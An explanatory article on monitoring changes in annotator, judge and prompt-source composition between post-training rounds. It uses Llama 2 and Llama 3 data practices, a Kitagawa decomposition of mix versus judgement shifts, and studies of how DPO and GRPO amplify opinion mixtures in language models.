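# Monitoring changes in the make-up of preference and feedback data between post-training rounds

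## How feedback data is collected and reused from round to round

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, in two main stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Post-training covers everything after that, and teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of post-training uses judgements from people or other models, who compare the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers train the next version on those judgements, collect new judgements of its answers, and train again. Each such cycle is called a post-training round.

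Feedback data often changes from one round to the next. A company may hire annotators in a new country, use a model for half of the judging, or start taking its prompts from a coding product instead of a chat window. Any of these can change which answers the next model tends to give, including on contested questions of politics, morals or risk, even if nobody intended it. Monitoring the make-up of feedback data means spotting changes in the data and estimating their effect before training or releasing the next model.

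### The training methods

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the effect of post-training by comparing how two models complete the same unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush and then moves on to other politicians, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a post-trained version of that model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

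Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, making those answers more probable, word by word. People used to write most of the answers, but according to Lambert, stronger models now generate most of them.

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, labeled "chosen" and "rejected" according to which one a judge preferred. The labels are relative, so the pair still carries information when both answers are wrong or both are right.

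A reward model is a language model that developers have converted to output a single score for how good an answer is. They fit it to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which puts the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer at $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 to 88%.

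In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the starting model. When the scores come from human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and coding, a program that checks the answer can often supply the reward instead.

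Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers relative to a frozen copy of the model. A setting called β controls how close the model must stay to that copy.

An AI judge, or judge model, evaluates answers in place of a human annotator. Developers give it a prompt, one or more answers and written criteria, and use its verdict or score as they would a person's. Anthropic's Constitutional AI made the method well known in 2022. A model chose the better of two answers using principles from a written "constitution", and Anthropic then used those choices for RLHF.

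### One record, from prompt to update

A feedback record contains a prompt, the candidate answers, one judgement of those answers, and who or what made it. Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 are old by the standards of the field, but they describe the path of such a record in unusual detail. The record's source can change at six points along that path.

Each record starts with a prompt. Annotators wrote the prompts for Llama 2, but prompts can also come from user traffic, from contractors who only write prompts, or from a model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they asked annotators for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, so this change in the prompts was deliberate.

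A model then generates the answers to be compared. Meta sampled the two answers from different variants of its model and varied the randomness of the sampling. The choice of model limits which preferences a judge can express. If both variants take the same side on drug policy, for example, a judge comparing their answers cannot favour the other side.

The next step is to judge the answers. Llama 2's annotators picked the better answer and graded how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. They worked through outside vendors. Touvron and colleagues noticed that model performance differed markedly depending on which platform or vendor supplied the answers for supervised fine-tuning. In other pipelines, the judge is a user clicking a thumbs-up, or another model.

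The same annotator can rate a response differently under different instructions. An explanation of how to build a bomb may count as helpful under one guideline and unsafe under another, so Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a separate reward model for each.

Some developers filter preference data after annotators have judged it. Meta's safety data for Llama 2 left out every case in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because Meta believed people would prefer safer answers anyway. This may be sensible, but it also removes one kind of disagreement from the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different filter, which kept only pairs where the annotator had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". A group of annotators who grade cautiously would lose more of their records under this rule than a group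 who grade boldly, regardless of which answers either group prefers.

Finally, developers set the record's training weight, which is how much it counts in the update. They can repeat a source, use only part of it, or fix its proportion in the mix. The Llama 2 safety reward model, for instance, was trained on safety data and helpfulness data in a ratio of 90 to 10. The weighted record then enters the loss function and slightly changes the model's parameters, but developers cannot tell from the finished model which record caused which change.

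The composition of a round is therefore best measured at the end of this path, as the share of feedback from each group of annotators, each AI judge and each prompt source after filtering and with the training weights applied. A composition shift is a change in those shares between rounds. Changing a filter or a weight can shift the composition even if the counts at collection stay the same.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

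Meta collected the Llama 2 preference data in 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last held 249,356. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to new annotators joining and existing ones getting faster. The first seven batches make up about 20% of the total and the final three about 45%, so the annotators working in the last weeks influenced the data far more than those working at the start.

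The Llama 2 team trained five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each round of tuning, it collected comparisons of answers from the latest version. A reward model is reliable on the sort of answers it has seen, and each new version wrote somewhat different ones, so collecting all the feedback at once would not have worked as well.

The early versions show that training only on the newest data can weaken a skill the model already had. They relied on rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and developers fine-tune the model on that answer. The third version learned only from samples that the second had produced, and it got worse at writing rhyming verse. For later versions, the team added the best samples from all earlier versions, and the problem went away. The report gives no figures for this,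 and the example concerns a skill rather than a value.

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it trained a reward model, used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled answers per prompt, fine-tuned on those picks along with other data, and finished with DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time but used mainly the most recent batches for DPO, because those contained answers closest to what the current model would write.

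Because of that split, an unusual batch affects the two stages very differently. Suppose there are six batches of equal size (Meta did not publish the real sizes), and one group of annotators supplied 10% of the first five and 40% of the sixth. The group's share would rise from 10% to 15% in the reward model's data, but from 10% to 40% in the DPO data if only the sixth batch is used there.

| Training stage in round six | Data used | Group's share in round five | Group's share in round six |
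|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | All batches so far | 10% | 15% |
| DPO | Latest batch only | 10% | 40% |

Keeping all the old data is a weaker safeguard when batches grow. If Meta had retrained a reward model on the full Llama 2 pool after every weekly batch, the newest batch would have made up 75% of the pool in week two, 30% in week seven and 18% in week fourteen. An odd batch also stays in the reward model's data for every later round unless someone removes it, whereas it leaves the DPO data as soon as a newer batch replaces it. Through the reward model, the odd batch also affects which answers are used for fine-tuning, so a team that checked only its DPO data would miss part of the effect.

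All of this concerns shares of data, not how much a given share changes a model's opinions. The effect depends partly on whether the chosen and rejected answers express different opinions.

### What is known about practice in 2025 and 2026

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers still rarely run the pipeline only once in production, since they keep updating the preference data, prompts, safety policies and reward models. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds, but their makers have not released the full details. Lambert also writes that a typical contract for human preference data runs about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks adjusting what they ask for, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. The instructions and filters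 may well change within a single purchase as a result.

The biggest gap in public knowledge is the share of preference judgements made by humans rather than AI, which nobody outside the companies knows for the latest models. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs about a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent, which gives developers an obvious reason to use more AI judgements. No developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

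Developers who use AI judges increasingly work from rubrics, lists of criteria against which a judge model scores an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds such criteria in the reports on the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that the documentation is often partial. GLM-5's developers, for example, list expressiveness and creativity among their criteria for chat and role-play data. A one-line edit to a rubric can change the verdict on every later record. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) concludes that developers should keep both the written principles and the judge model under version control, as they do with software, and test again whenever either changes.

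The order of training has changed too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each of several domains, such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, with reward models tailored to each. A single model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the experts. Lambert counts more than ten experts behind DeepSeek-V4 and nine behind Kimi K3, but adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about the technique. Tracking composition as one set of shares for the whole round would hide which expert's preference data had shifted and how much that could affect the final model. The shift reaches the final model only through that expert, and its effect depends on which prompts the final model trains on and how much weight the expert gets on them.

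### Expressed values, and what the measure misses

We can only say that a new batch has changed a model's values if we can measure them. A model's expressed values are the positions it takes, on average, when asked questions that call for a value judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" This excludes factual questions such as "What is the current immigration rate?"

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, turn this into numbers. They took questions that people in 75 countries had put to chatbots, sorted them into 11 topics and kept 50 per topic, 550 in all. The model under test answers each question five times, in at most 256 tokens (roughly 200 words). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimates for each answer the probability that it supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The average over all answers on a topic gives three numbers that add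 up to one, and those three numbers are the model's value on that topic:

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,], \quad s \in \{\text{support}, \text{neutral}, \text{oppose}\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $T$ the topic, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer. Two of the researchers checked the classifier by hand on 100 answers and agreed with its output on 92% of them.

Drift is the change in these numbers from before training to after it. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, changed that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The measure therefore detects differences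 between data sources, at least in small models and when the whole dataset changes.

This method also loses a good deal of information. A model that firmly supports immigration on half the questions and firmly opposes it on the other half gets the same topic score as one that picks a side at random each time. "Neutral" covers a refusal, a balanced survey of the arguments and a noncommittal answer. The three stances do not record how strongly the model holds a position or the reasons it gives. Short answers to single questions cannot show whether it gives way when a user pushes back, or tells a conservative one thing and a progressive another. A list of opinion questions also misses values that show up when nobody has asked for an opinion, such as in which risks a model mentions to a patient or which shortcuts it takes while writing code. The classifier is itself a language model, so if a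 team switches to a newer one between rounds, the scores can change even when the model under test has not.

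## Telling a change in the mix from a change in judgement

The average verdict in a batch of feedback can change even if every annotator judges as before. Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers in which one agrees more with the user's apparent beliefs, and they prefer that answer 54% of the time in one round and 50% in the next. The annotators may have become less tolerant of flattery, or the developer may have bought more judgements from people who never liked it much. The developer can correct for a change in the mix by adjusting how heavily examples are weighted in training, but if judgement has changed, it would need to check the annotators' instructions and possibly collect new data.

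### Composition shift and judgement shift

Call $w_k$ the share of a round's feedback that comes from source $k$, counted with training weights, and $r_k$ the rate at which that source gives the verdict of interest, here a preference for the more agreeable answer. The pooled rate for the round is

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

A composition shift changes the shares $w_k$. In a judgement shift, the same source judges the same kind of item differently, so $r_k$ changes even when the items stay the same.

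In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P(x)$, while the probability of each label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ does not. If $y$ is the verdict and $x$ covers the prompt, the answers and the source of the judgement, a composition shift is a covariate shift and a judgement shift is a concept shift.

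Storkey (2009) describes an even closer match, "source component shift", in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. It occurs when data come from several sources with different characteristics and the proportions change. One example is a product made in several factories, where the share from each factory depends on the retailer's supply chain.

Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what $x$ includes. A reward model normally gets the prompt and the answers but not the identity of the annotator. If annotators from group B replace those from group A, the likely verdict changes on any pair of answers the two groups disagree about. For the reward model this is a concept shift, even though no annotator has changed their mind. Attributing the shift to the mix requires knowing which group gave each verdict.

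Feedback data can easily change in both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside as rarer and too hard to solve, but they were considering a classifier that must work under new conditions. Here the developer has the verdicts from both rounds and only needs to explain the difference between two averages, which is much easier.

### The Kitagawa decomposition

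Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for separating these two kinds of change in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two death rates came from one population being older. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* (2025) uses her method to separate changes in mothers' ages and in the share of multiple births from changes in risk within each group.

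Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. For two rounds of feedback it becomes

$$R_2 - R_1 = \underbrace{\sum_k (w_{k,2} - w_{k,1})\,\frac{r_{k,1} + r_{k,2}}{2}}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{w_{k,1} + w_{k,2}}{2}\,(r_{k,2} - r_{k,1})}_{\text{judgement}}$$

The mix term multiplies each source's change in share by its average rate over the two rounds. The judgement term multiplies each source's change in rate by its average share. The two terms add up exactly to the change in the pooled rate, with no statistical assumptions.

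In the opening example, suppose group A's share of the feedback fell from 70% to 40% while group B's rose from 30% to 60%, and both groups came to prefer the agreeable answer slightly more.

| | Share of feedback | Rate of preferring the agreeable answer | Mix (points) | Judgement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% → 40% | 60% → 62% | −0.30 × 61 = −18.3 | 0.55 × 2 = +1.1 |
| Group B | 30% → 60% | 40% → 42% | +0.30 × 41 = +12.3 | 0.45 × 2 = +0.9 |
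| Pooled | | 54% → 50% | −6.0 | +2.0 |

The pooled rate fell by four points although both groups' rates rose, an example of Simpson's paradox. The change in mix contributed −6 points and the change in judgement +2. If the developer weighted the new data back to the old 70/30 split, the rate would be 56%, two points above where it started. Only the sum of the groups' mix entries is informative, because one group's share can only rise if another's falls.

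An unchanged average can hide two shifts that cancel out. With the same change in shares, if A stays at 60% while B rises from 40% to 50%, the pooled rate is 54% in both rounds, but the change in mix contributes −4.5 points and the change in judgement +4.5. An alert based only on the pooled rate would miss both shifts.

This second case also shows that the split depends on the choice of formula. Kitagawa had a three-part version too, with a separate term for the interaction between changes in share and changes in rate. With the first round as the baseline, it gives −6 points for the mix, +3 for judgement and +3 for the interaction, which exists because B grew and changed its rate at the same time. The two-part formula divides the interaction equally between mix and judgement. In the table above, the interaction is zero because both groups' rates rose by the same amount. A team that compares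 results across many rounds should use the same version throughout.

As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, the method needs only the shares and rates, not individual records. A vendor that will not identify its annotators could still supply those figures. The method can also handle several factors at once, such as annotator group, prompt source and the model that wrote the answers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993) gives formulas for any number of factors. It also warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race may help predict whether a person is poor, yet explain little of the change in poverty between two years if the population's racial make-up hardly changed. Similarly, an annotator group with unusual opinions contributes nothing to the mix term if no group's share has changed.

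*The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* (2026), which applies the method to deaths of men and women, cautions that this arithmetic split does not by itself identify a mechanism. A developer cannot tell from a judgement term of +2 whether the annotators' opinions, their instructions or something else changed.

### Groups that are too coarse

Oaxaca and Sierminska call the second term the "residual". It contains every change that the chosen groups don't capture, including changes in the mix within a group.

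Group A's rate rose from 60% to 62%, which could happen without any annotator changing how they judge. Suppose the group has ten annotators, nine of whom prefer the agreeable answer 58% of the time and one 78% of the time. If they all do equal amounts of work, the group's rate is 60%. If the tenth annotator's share of the group's judgements grows from 10% to 20%, the rate rises to 62%.

Group B's rise from 40% to 42% could come from a change in its prompts. Suppose its members prefer the agreeable answer on 35% of everyday questions and 60% of requests for personal advice. If advice requests grew from 20% to 28% of the group's work, that would account for the whole rise. Records that separated the two kinds of prompt would then remove the +2 points attributed to judgement in the worked example, and the change in mix would explain the entire four-point fall.

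Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that a pure covariate shift can stop being one when an analyst drops details or merges categories. Merging is safe against any change in the mix only if the lost detail would not have helped to predict the label. For annotators, this means everyone in a group would have to give each label at the same rate on the same kind of item, which no real group will do exactly.

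Making the groups ever smaller does not solve the problem either. Fifty annotator groups, twenty prompt sources and three answering models make 3,000 combinations, so a batch of 60,000 records would average only 20 per combination. A rate near 50% based on 20 independent verdicts has a standard error of about 11 points, far larger than the shifts in the example. Sensible groups therefore separate people and prompts with clearly different rates, but keep enough records in each group to measure those rates. A significance test can help judge whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

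### The same people under new instructions

If the developer tells the same annotators to mark down flattery, and they judge the same kinds of items in the same proportions, the shares stay the same and the rates fall. This is a judgement shift by definition, even though the annotators' own opinions may not have changed.

When a guideline changes, the developer can record its version next to the annotator group and keep the group as one source. If "group A under the new guideline" were treated as a separate source, the old group A would drop to a share of zero, and its replacement would have no earlier rate for comparison. Recording the version also lets the developer check whether the rates jumped when the guideline changed or had been drifting for weeks.

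*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that fatigue and interface design also affect people's verdicts. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), temporary states such as fatigue act as extra noise in the labels if they vary independently between people and over time, and centre on a stable preference. They may not if the whole pool stays in an altered state, for example because a new deadline leaves everyone rushed for a month. The reward model then learns partly from the rushed preferences, and collecting more data under the same deadline will not correct for them.

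### Sources with no earlier round

The Kitagawa formula needs each vendor's rate for both months, but a vendor hired this month has no rate for last month. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) faced the same problem in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, where they explain why a prediction model does worse on new data. They compare the relationship between inputs and labels only on the kinds of cases that both datasets contain, and report the effect of the remaining cases separately. To find the shared cases, they train a classifier to predict which dataset a case came from, and give the most weight to cases that it cannot classify confidently.

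A simple version works for annotators. Suppose that in round two group A supplies 50% of the feedback at a rate of 62%, group B supplies 30% at 42%, and a new group C supplies 20% at 30%. The pooled rate falls from 54% to 49.6%. Among A and B, it rises from 54% to 54.5%, because the change in mix lowers it by 1.5 points and the change in judgement raises it by 2. C's arrival then lowers the pooled rate by 4.9 points. That figure reflects how C differs from A and B in round two, so we can't tell from it whether C's judgement has changed.

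Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value where the two datasets do not overlap. They instead match cases in one dataset with similar cases in the other and compare their labels. They tested this method on enzyme data and images. It could plausibly help with new prompts, since software can estimate how similar two texts are. There is no equally obvious way to measure how similar two people are, such as a nurse in Manila and a student in Ohio, and the result would depend heavily on the measure chosen.

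### Changed weights with unchanged counts

Suppose two groups each supply 1,000 records in both rounds. The first group prefers the agreeable answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the developer doubles the training weight of the second group, its share of the total weight rises from 50% to 67%, and the weighted rate falls from 50% to 46.7%. A dashboard that only counts records would not show this change in the mix.

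Some training methods also make a record's influence depend on the verdict itself. When Touvron and colleagues trained the reward models for Llama 2, they added to the loss a margin $m$ by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

In the larger of the two versions they tried, $m$ was 3 for pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. When the model gives both answers the same score, the gradient pushing the scores apart is 0.95 for a "significantly better" record and 0.5 for a "negligibly better" one. A group that often gives strong ratings therefore has more influence than its share of the records suggests. If its members start giving strong ratings more often, their influence grows even if their share and the answers they prefer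 stay the same.

### Llama 2's changing ratings

Over the 14 weekly batches of data Meta collected for Llama 2, the share of pairs that annotators marked "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues say this happened because each new version of the model wrote better answers, so annotators increasingly had to choose between two good ones. The same change could also look like a shift in judgement, with annotators becoming less decisive or less careful.

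If that is right, the annotators' standards may not have changed. A decomposition by annotator group would still attribute the change to judgement, because "negligibly better" verdicts would be more common within each group. Adding the answering model as a factor would help only where the same version supplied answers in several batches. A version that appears in a single batch presents the same problem as a newly hired vendor.

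Over the same weeks, however, the number of annotators grew, the prompts got harder and Meta asked for longer conversations. The published ratings combine all the annotators, so they cannot show how much each change contributed. Touvron and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they could have tested it directly by having annotators judge some of the early pairs again in later weeks, as with an anchor set. If annotators still rated the same answers "significantly better", that would have shown that their standards had not changed.

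The change in ratings also affects how developers should read a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with the annotators. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones. If 10% of all pairs moved from the top category to the bottom one, overall accuracy would fall by 2.6 points even if accuracy within each category stayed the same. A team that saw only the overall figure might blame careless annotators or a worse reward model, when the answers had become harder to tell apart. Reporting accuracy separately for each rating would help avoid this mistake.

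## How the mix of opinions in the data changes a model's values

In the worked example above, the share of judgements favouring the more agreeable answer fell from 54% to 50% between two rounds. The behaviour of a model trained on those judgements can change by much more than four points. Suppose a developer uses DPO at a typical setting, runs it to completion, and starts each time from a model that gives the agreeable answer half the time. After training on the first round's data, the model would give that answer about 83% of the time, compared with 50% after training on the second round's data.

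### From the share of labels to the share of answers

Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, that express opposite opinions, and let a share $p$ of the labels favour A. Under DPO, each answer has an implied reward, which Bhatia and colleagues write out. It is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the answer's probability, plus a term that is the same for both answers. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi$ for the trained one, the difference in reward is

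$$r_A - r_B = \beta \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge prefers A with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. The training loss is lowest when that probability equals the actual share $p$, which requires $r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting the two equations together gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

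If the starting model is evenly split, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds of A are the label odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β produces the same odds if its reward model fits the labels exactly.

The table shows how often a fully trained model would give answer A. A lower β means a weaker pull towards the starting model.

| Labels favouring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
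|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 46% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the split in the labels. At β = 0.1, as in both main experiments below, lowering $p$ from 52% to 48% lowers the model's corresponding share from about 69% to 31%. Training rewards the answer a judge is more likely to prefer, and when the pull towards the starting model is weak, there is little penalty for giving that answer nearly every time.

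If each round starts from the model that the last one produced, the effect compounds. Labels that split 52 to 48 in favour of A would take an evenly split model to choosing A 69% of the time after one round, 83% after two and 99% after six. These figures are only arithmetic. In real training the shift slows, because as the model comes to favour A, fewer of the answer pairs sampled from it will contain B.

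The formula also covers a model that already leans one way. When the labels are evenly split, the last factor is 1, so a model that gives A 90% of the time will still do so after training. For the model to give A and B equally often, about 55% of labels would have to favour B, or about 67% if it started out giving A 99.9% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, should reproduce the mix of opinions in its data, because its loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as that answer appears in the data. If 60% of the examples give answer A, a fully trained model should in theory give A 60% of the time, even if it previously preferred another answer.

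### Training on eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied $p$ directly. They used multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center surveys of the US public, and kept those where two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans (200 questions), college graduates with people who had at most a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants with everyone else (104). They trained on half the questions in each set, using 25 reworded versions of each question, and held out the other half to test whether a learned preference spreads to new questions.

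For each pair of groups, the researchers built eleven training sets with the same questions. The share of examples that used the first group's answer as the correct or preferred one rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, which are all base models, meaning models with no earlier post-training.

Every model began with SFT, which taught it to reply with an option number. One training path stopped there, and the other four added DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt (eight in this study) and training favours those that score above their average. With probability $p$, Liu and colleagues rewarded answers that matched the first group's view, and otherwise they rewarded answers that matched the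 second group's. They used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the main experiment, the last stage of each path used the unbalanced mixture and the earlier stages used balanced data.

The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model sides with the first group, leaving out answers that match neither:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model's top choice matches each group's most common answer. The amplification score measures how far agreement overshoots the mixture. It is $\text{Agr} - p$ when $p$ is above 50% and $p - \text{Agr}$ when $p$ is below 50%. A model that agrees with Democrats on 75% of questions after training on 60% Democratic answers scores 15 points.

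The following scores from Liu and colleagues are averages over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures where amplification is possible. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
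| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, training amplified the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path. The exception was Qwen3 on education after GRPO followed by DPO, at −5.7 points.

The models moved towards the majority even on uncovered questions, which they had never seen. Most of this movement came as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, and then it levelled off. The score on these questions is negative because the models moved less far than the mixture did. Developers will therefore overestimate how far a shift reaches if they test only on questions resembling the training data, and may miss most of it if they test only on unrelated questions.

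The formula correctly predicts the direction of the shift under DPO but overestimates its size. After DPO, Llama sided with Democrats on 75% of covered questions when 60% of the labels were Democratic, and on 24% when 40% were. Complete optimization would have put these figures close to 100% and 0%.

GRPO does not fit the formula at all. Without a penalty, it implies that even the slightest majority should win completely, yet the two paths ending in GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO runs out of signal because it learns only from differences among the model's own answers. If a model gives the less likely answer 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight will contain it. This would also explain why the order of training matters. After DPO, the model gives the same answer nearly every time, so GRPO has few differences to learn from. DPO still works after GRPO because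 its pairs always contain both answers.

Liu and colleagues also trained versions that write out their reasoning before choosing. In these versions, agreement on covered questions rose roughly in line with the mixture, so the models still learned the majority's preference but mostly didn't amplify it. Today's leading models reason before many of their answers, so the direct-answer figures may overstate amplification in those models.

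### Does supervised fine-tuning really amplify?

The 15-point amplification under SFT seems to contradict the theory that SFT should reproduce the mix of opinions in the data. The most likely explanation is that the agreement score counts only the model's top choice, so a model that gives the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would score 100% agreement with Democrats.

If labels were assigned at random to the 25 versions of each question, a 60% Democratic mixture would give Democrats a majority of the labels on about 85% of questions. A model that reproduced each question's label shares exactly and gave its most likely answer would therefore score about 85%. Llama scored 72% after SFT, so by this rough estimate, extra amplification isn't needed to explain its score.

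Liu and colleagues tested for this by recomputing agreement from the models' full probabilities. Amplification shrank on every path, most of all under SFT, but remained on average. Their new score has a similar problem, however, because it compares the model with the groups' survey answers, which were often close to each other. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans chose "yes". A model that says "yes" 70% of the time exactly matches a 70% mixture, but it gets an agreement score of 100% because it is at least as far towards "yes" as the Democrats.

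How the developer runs the model determines whether users see its range of likely answers or only the top one. If the model always gives its most likely answer, a 60% majority in the data can become near-unanimity in the output, whereas the minority view still appears if the model samples answers according to their probabilities.

The multiple-choice format is a more serious limitation. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbering, the direction of the effect usually reversed too. The models had mostly learned which number to pick rather than which opinion to express. Amplification still occurred after several other changes, including using different random seeds, training all the model's parameters, and adding five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question. But these results are weak evidence of how far the opinions in a model's written answers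 would shift.

### How hard a learned preference is to remove

A developer who finds an unwanted shift may hope to correct it in the next round. Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama that sided with Democrats on from 0% to 99% of covered questions, then trained each version further on all eleven data mixtures.

A second round of SFT removed every preference, as the theory predicts. All eleven versions reached an even split when the new data contained 40% to 60% Democratic answers.

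DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, which also fits the formula. The version trained only on Republican answers became neutral when 70% of the new labels were Democratic. The version trained only on Democratic answers switched to favouring Republican answers when the Republican share of new labels rose from 60% to 70%. Under the formula, a 70% threshold implies that the starting model gave its favoured answer about 4,800 times the probability of the other, which is plausible for a model trained only on one side's answers.

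With GRPO, the fully Republican version stayed Republican even when every label was Democratic, presumably because it gave Democratic answers too rarely for training to reward them. The fully Democratic version became neutral only when at least 80% of the labels were Republican.

Combining DPO and GRPO generally made a preference even harder to remove. With DPO followed by GRPO, no mixture restored an even split for four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen3 versions and eight of the OLMo versions. With GRPO followed by DPO, the counts were three, seven and zero. This test was harsher than for a single extra stage, because the first two stages both taught the original preference. Even so, DPO followed by GRPO had amplified the mixture least in the main experiment, so a training sequence that amplifies the mixture only a little can still produce a preference that is hard to correct.

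Models that currently give similar answers can also behave differently because of their training history. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that all favoured Democrats after two stages of training. After the first stage, some had been neutral and others had favoured Republicans. When told to ignore the question and output the Republican answer, the previously neutral models changed 39% of their Democratic answers, while the previously Republican ones changed only 2%.

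Changing the weights had the opposite result. When the researchers halved the changes that the last stage had made to the model, 13% of Democratic answers flipped in the models that had started neutral and 59% in those that had started Republican. Both groups would score similarly on stance questions asked before release, although the earlier preference was much easier to bring back in the models that had started Republican.

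### Preferences that spread through ordinary tasks

Developers often use one model's answers to train another. Liu and colleagues tested whether this passes on the first model's opinions even when the training data contain no opinion questions. They chose pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences as teachers and had each answer 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or grade-school mathematics. Then they trained three smaller models on the answers.

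The students leaned slightly towards their teachers' side. The two teachers in a pair differed in agreement by 63 points on average. Their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points on covered questions, or 2% to 9% of the teachers' gap, depending on the student model.

That is small compared with the variation between training runs. When Liu and colleagues repeated their opinion training with different random seeds, agreement typically varied by one to eight points. A single student's lean could be due to chance, but the average gap was positive for every student model, task, pair of groups and teacher training path, which is unlikely to happen by chance. This result concerns models that write training answers, but models that judge answers can also pass on traits.

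### Preference data with little disagreement about values

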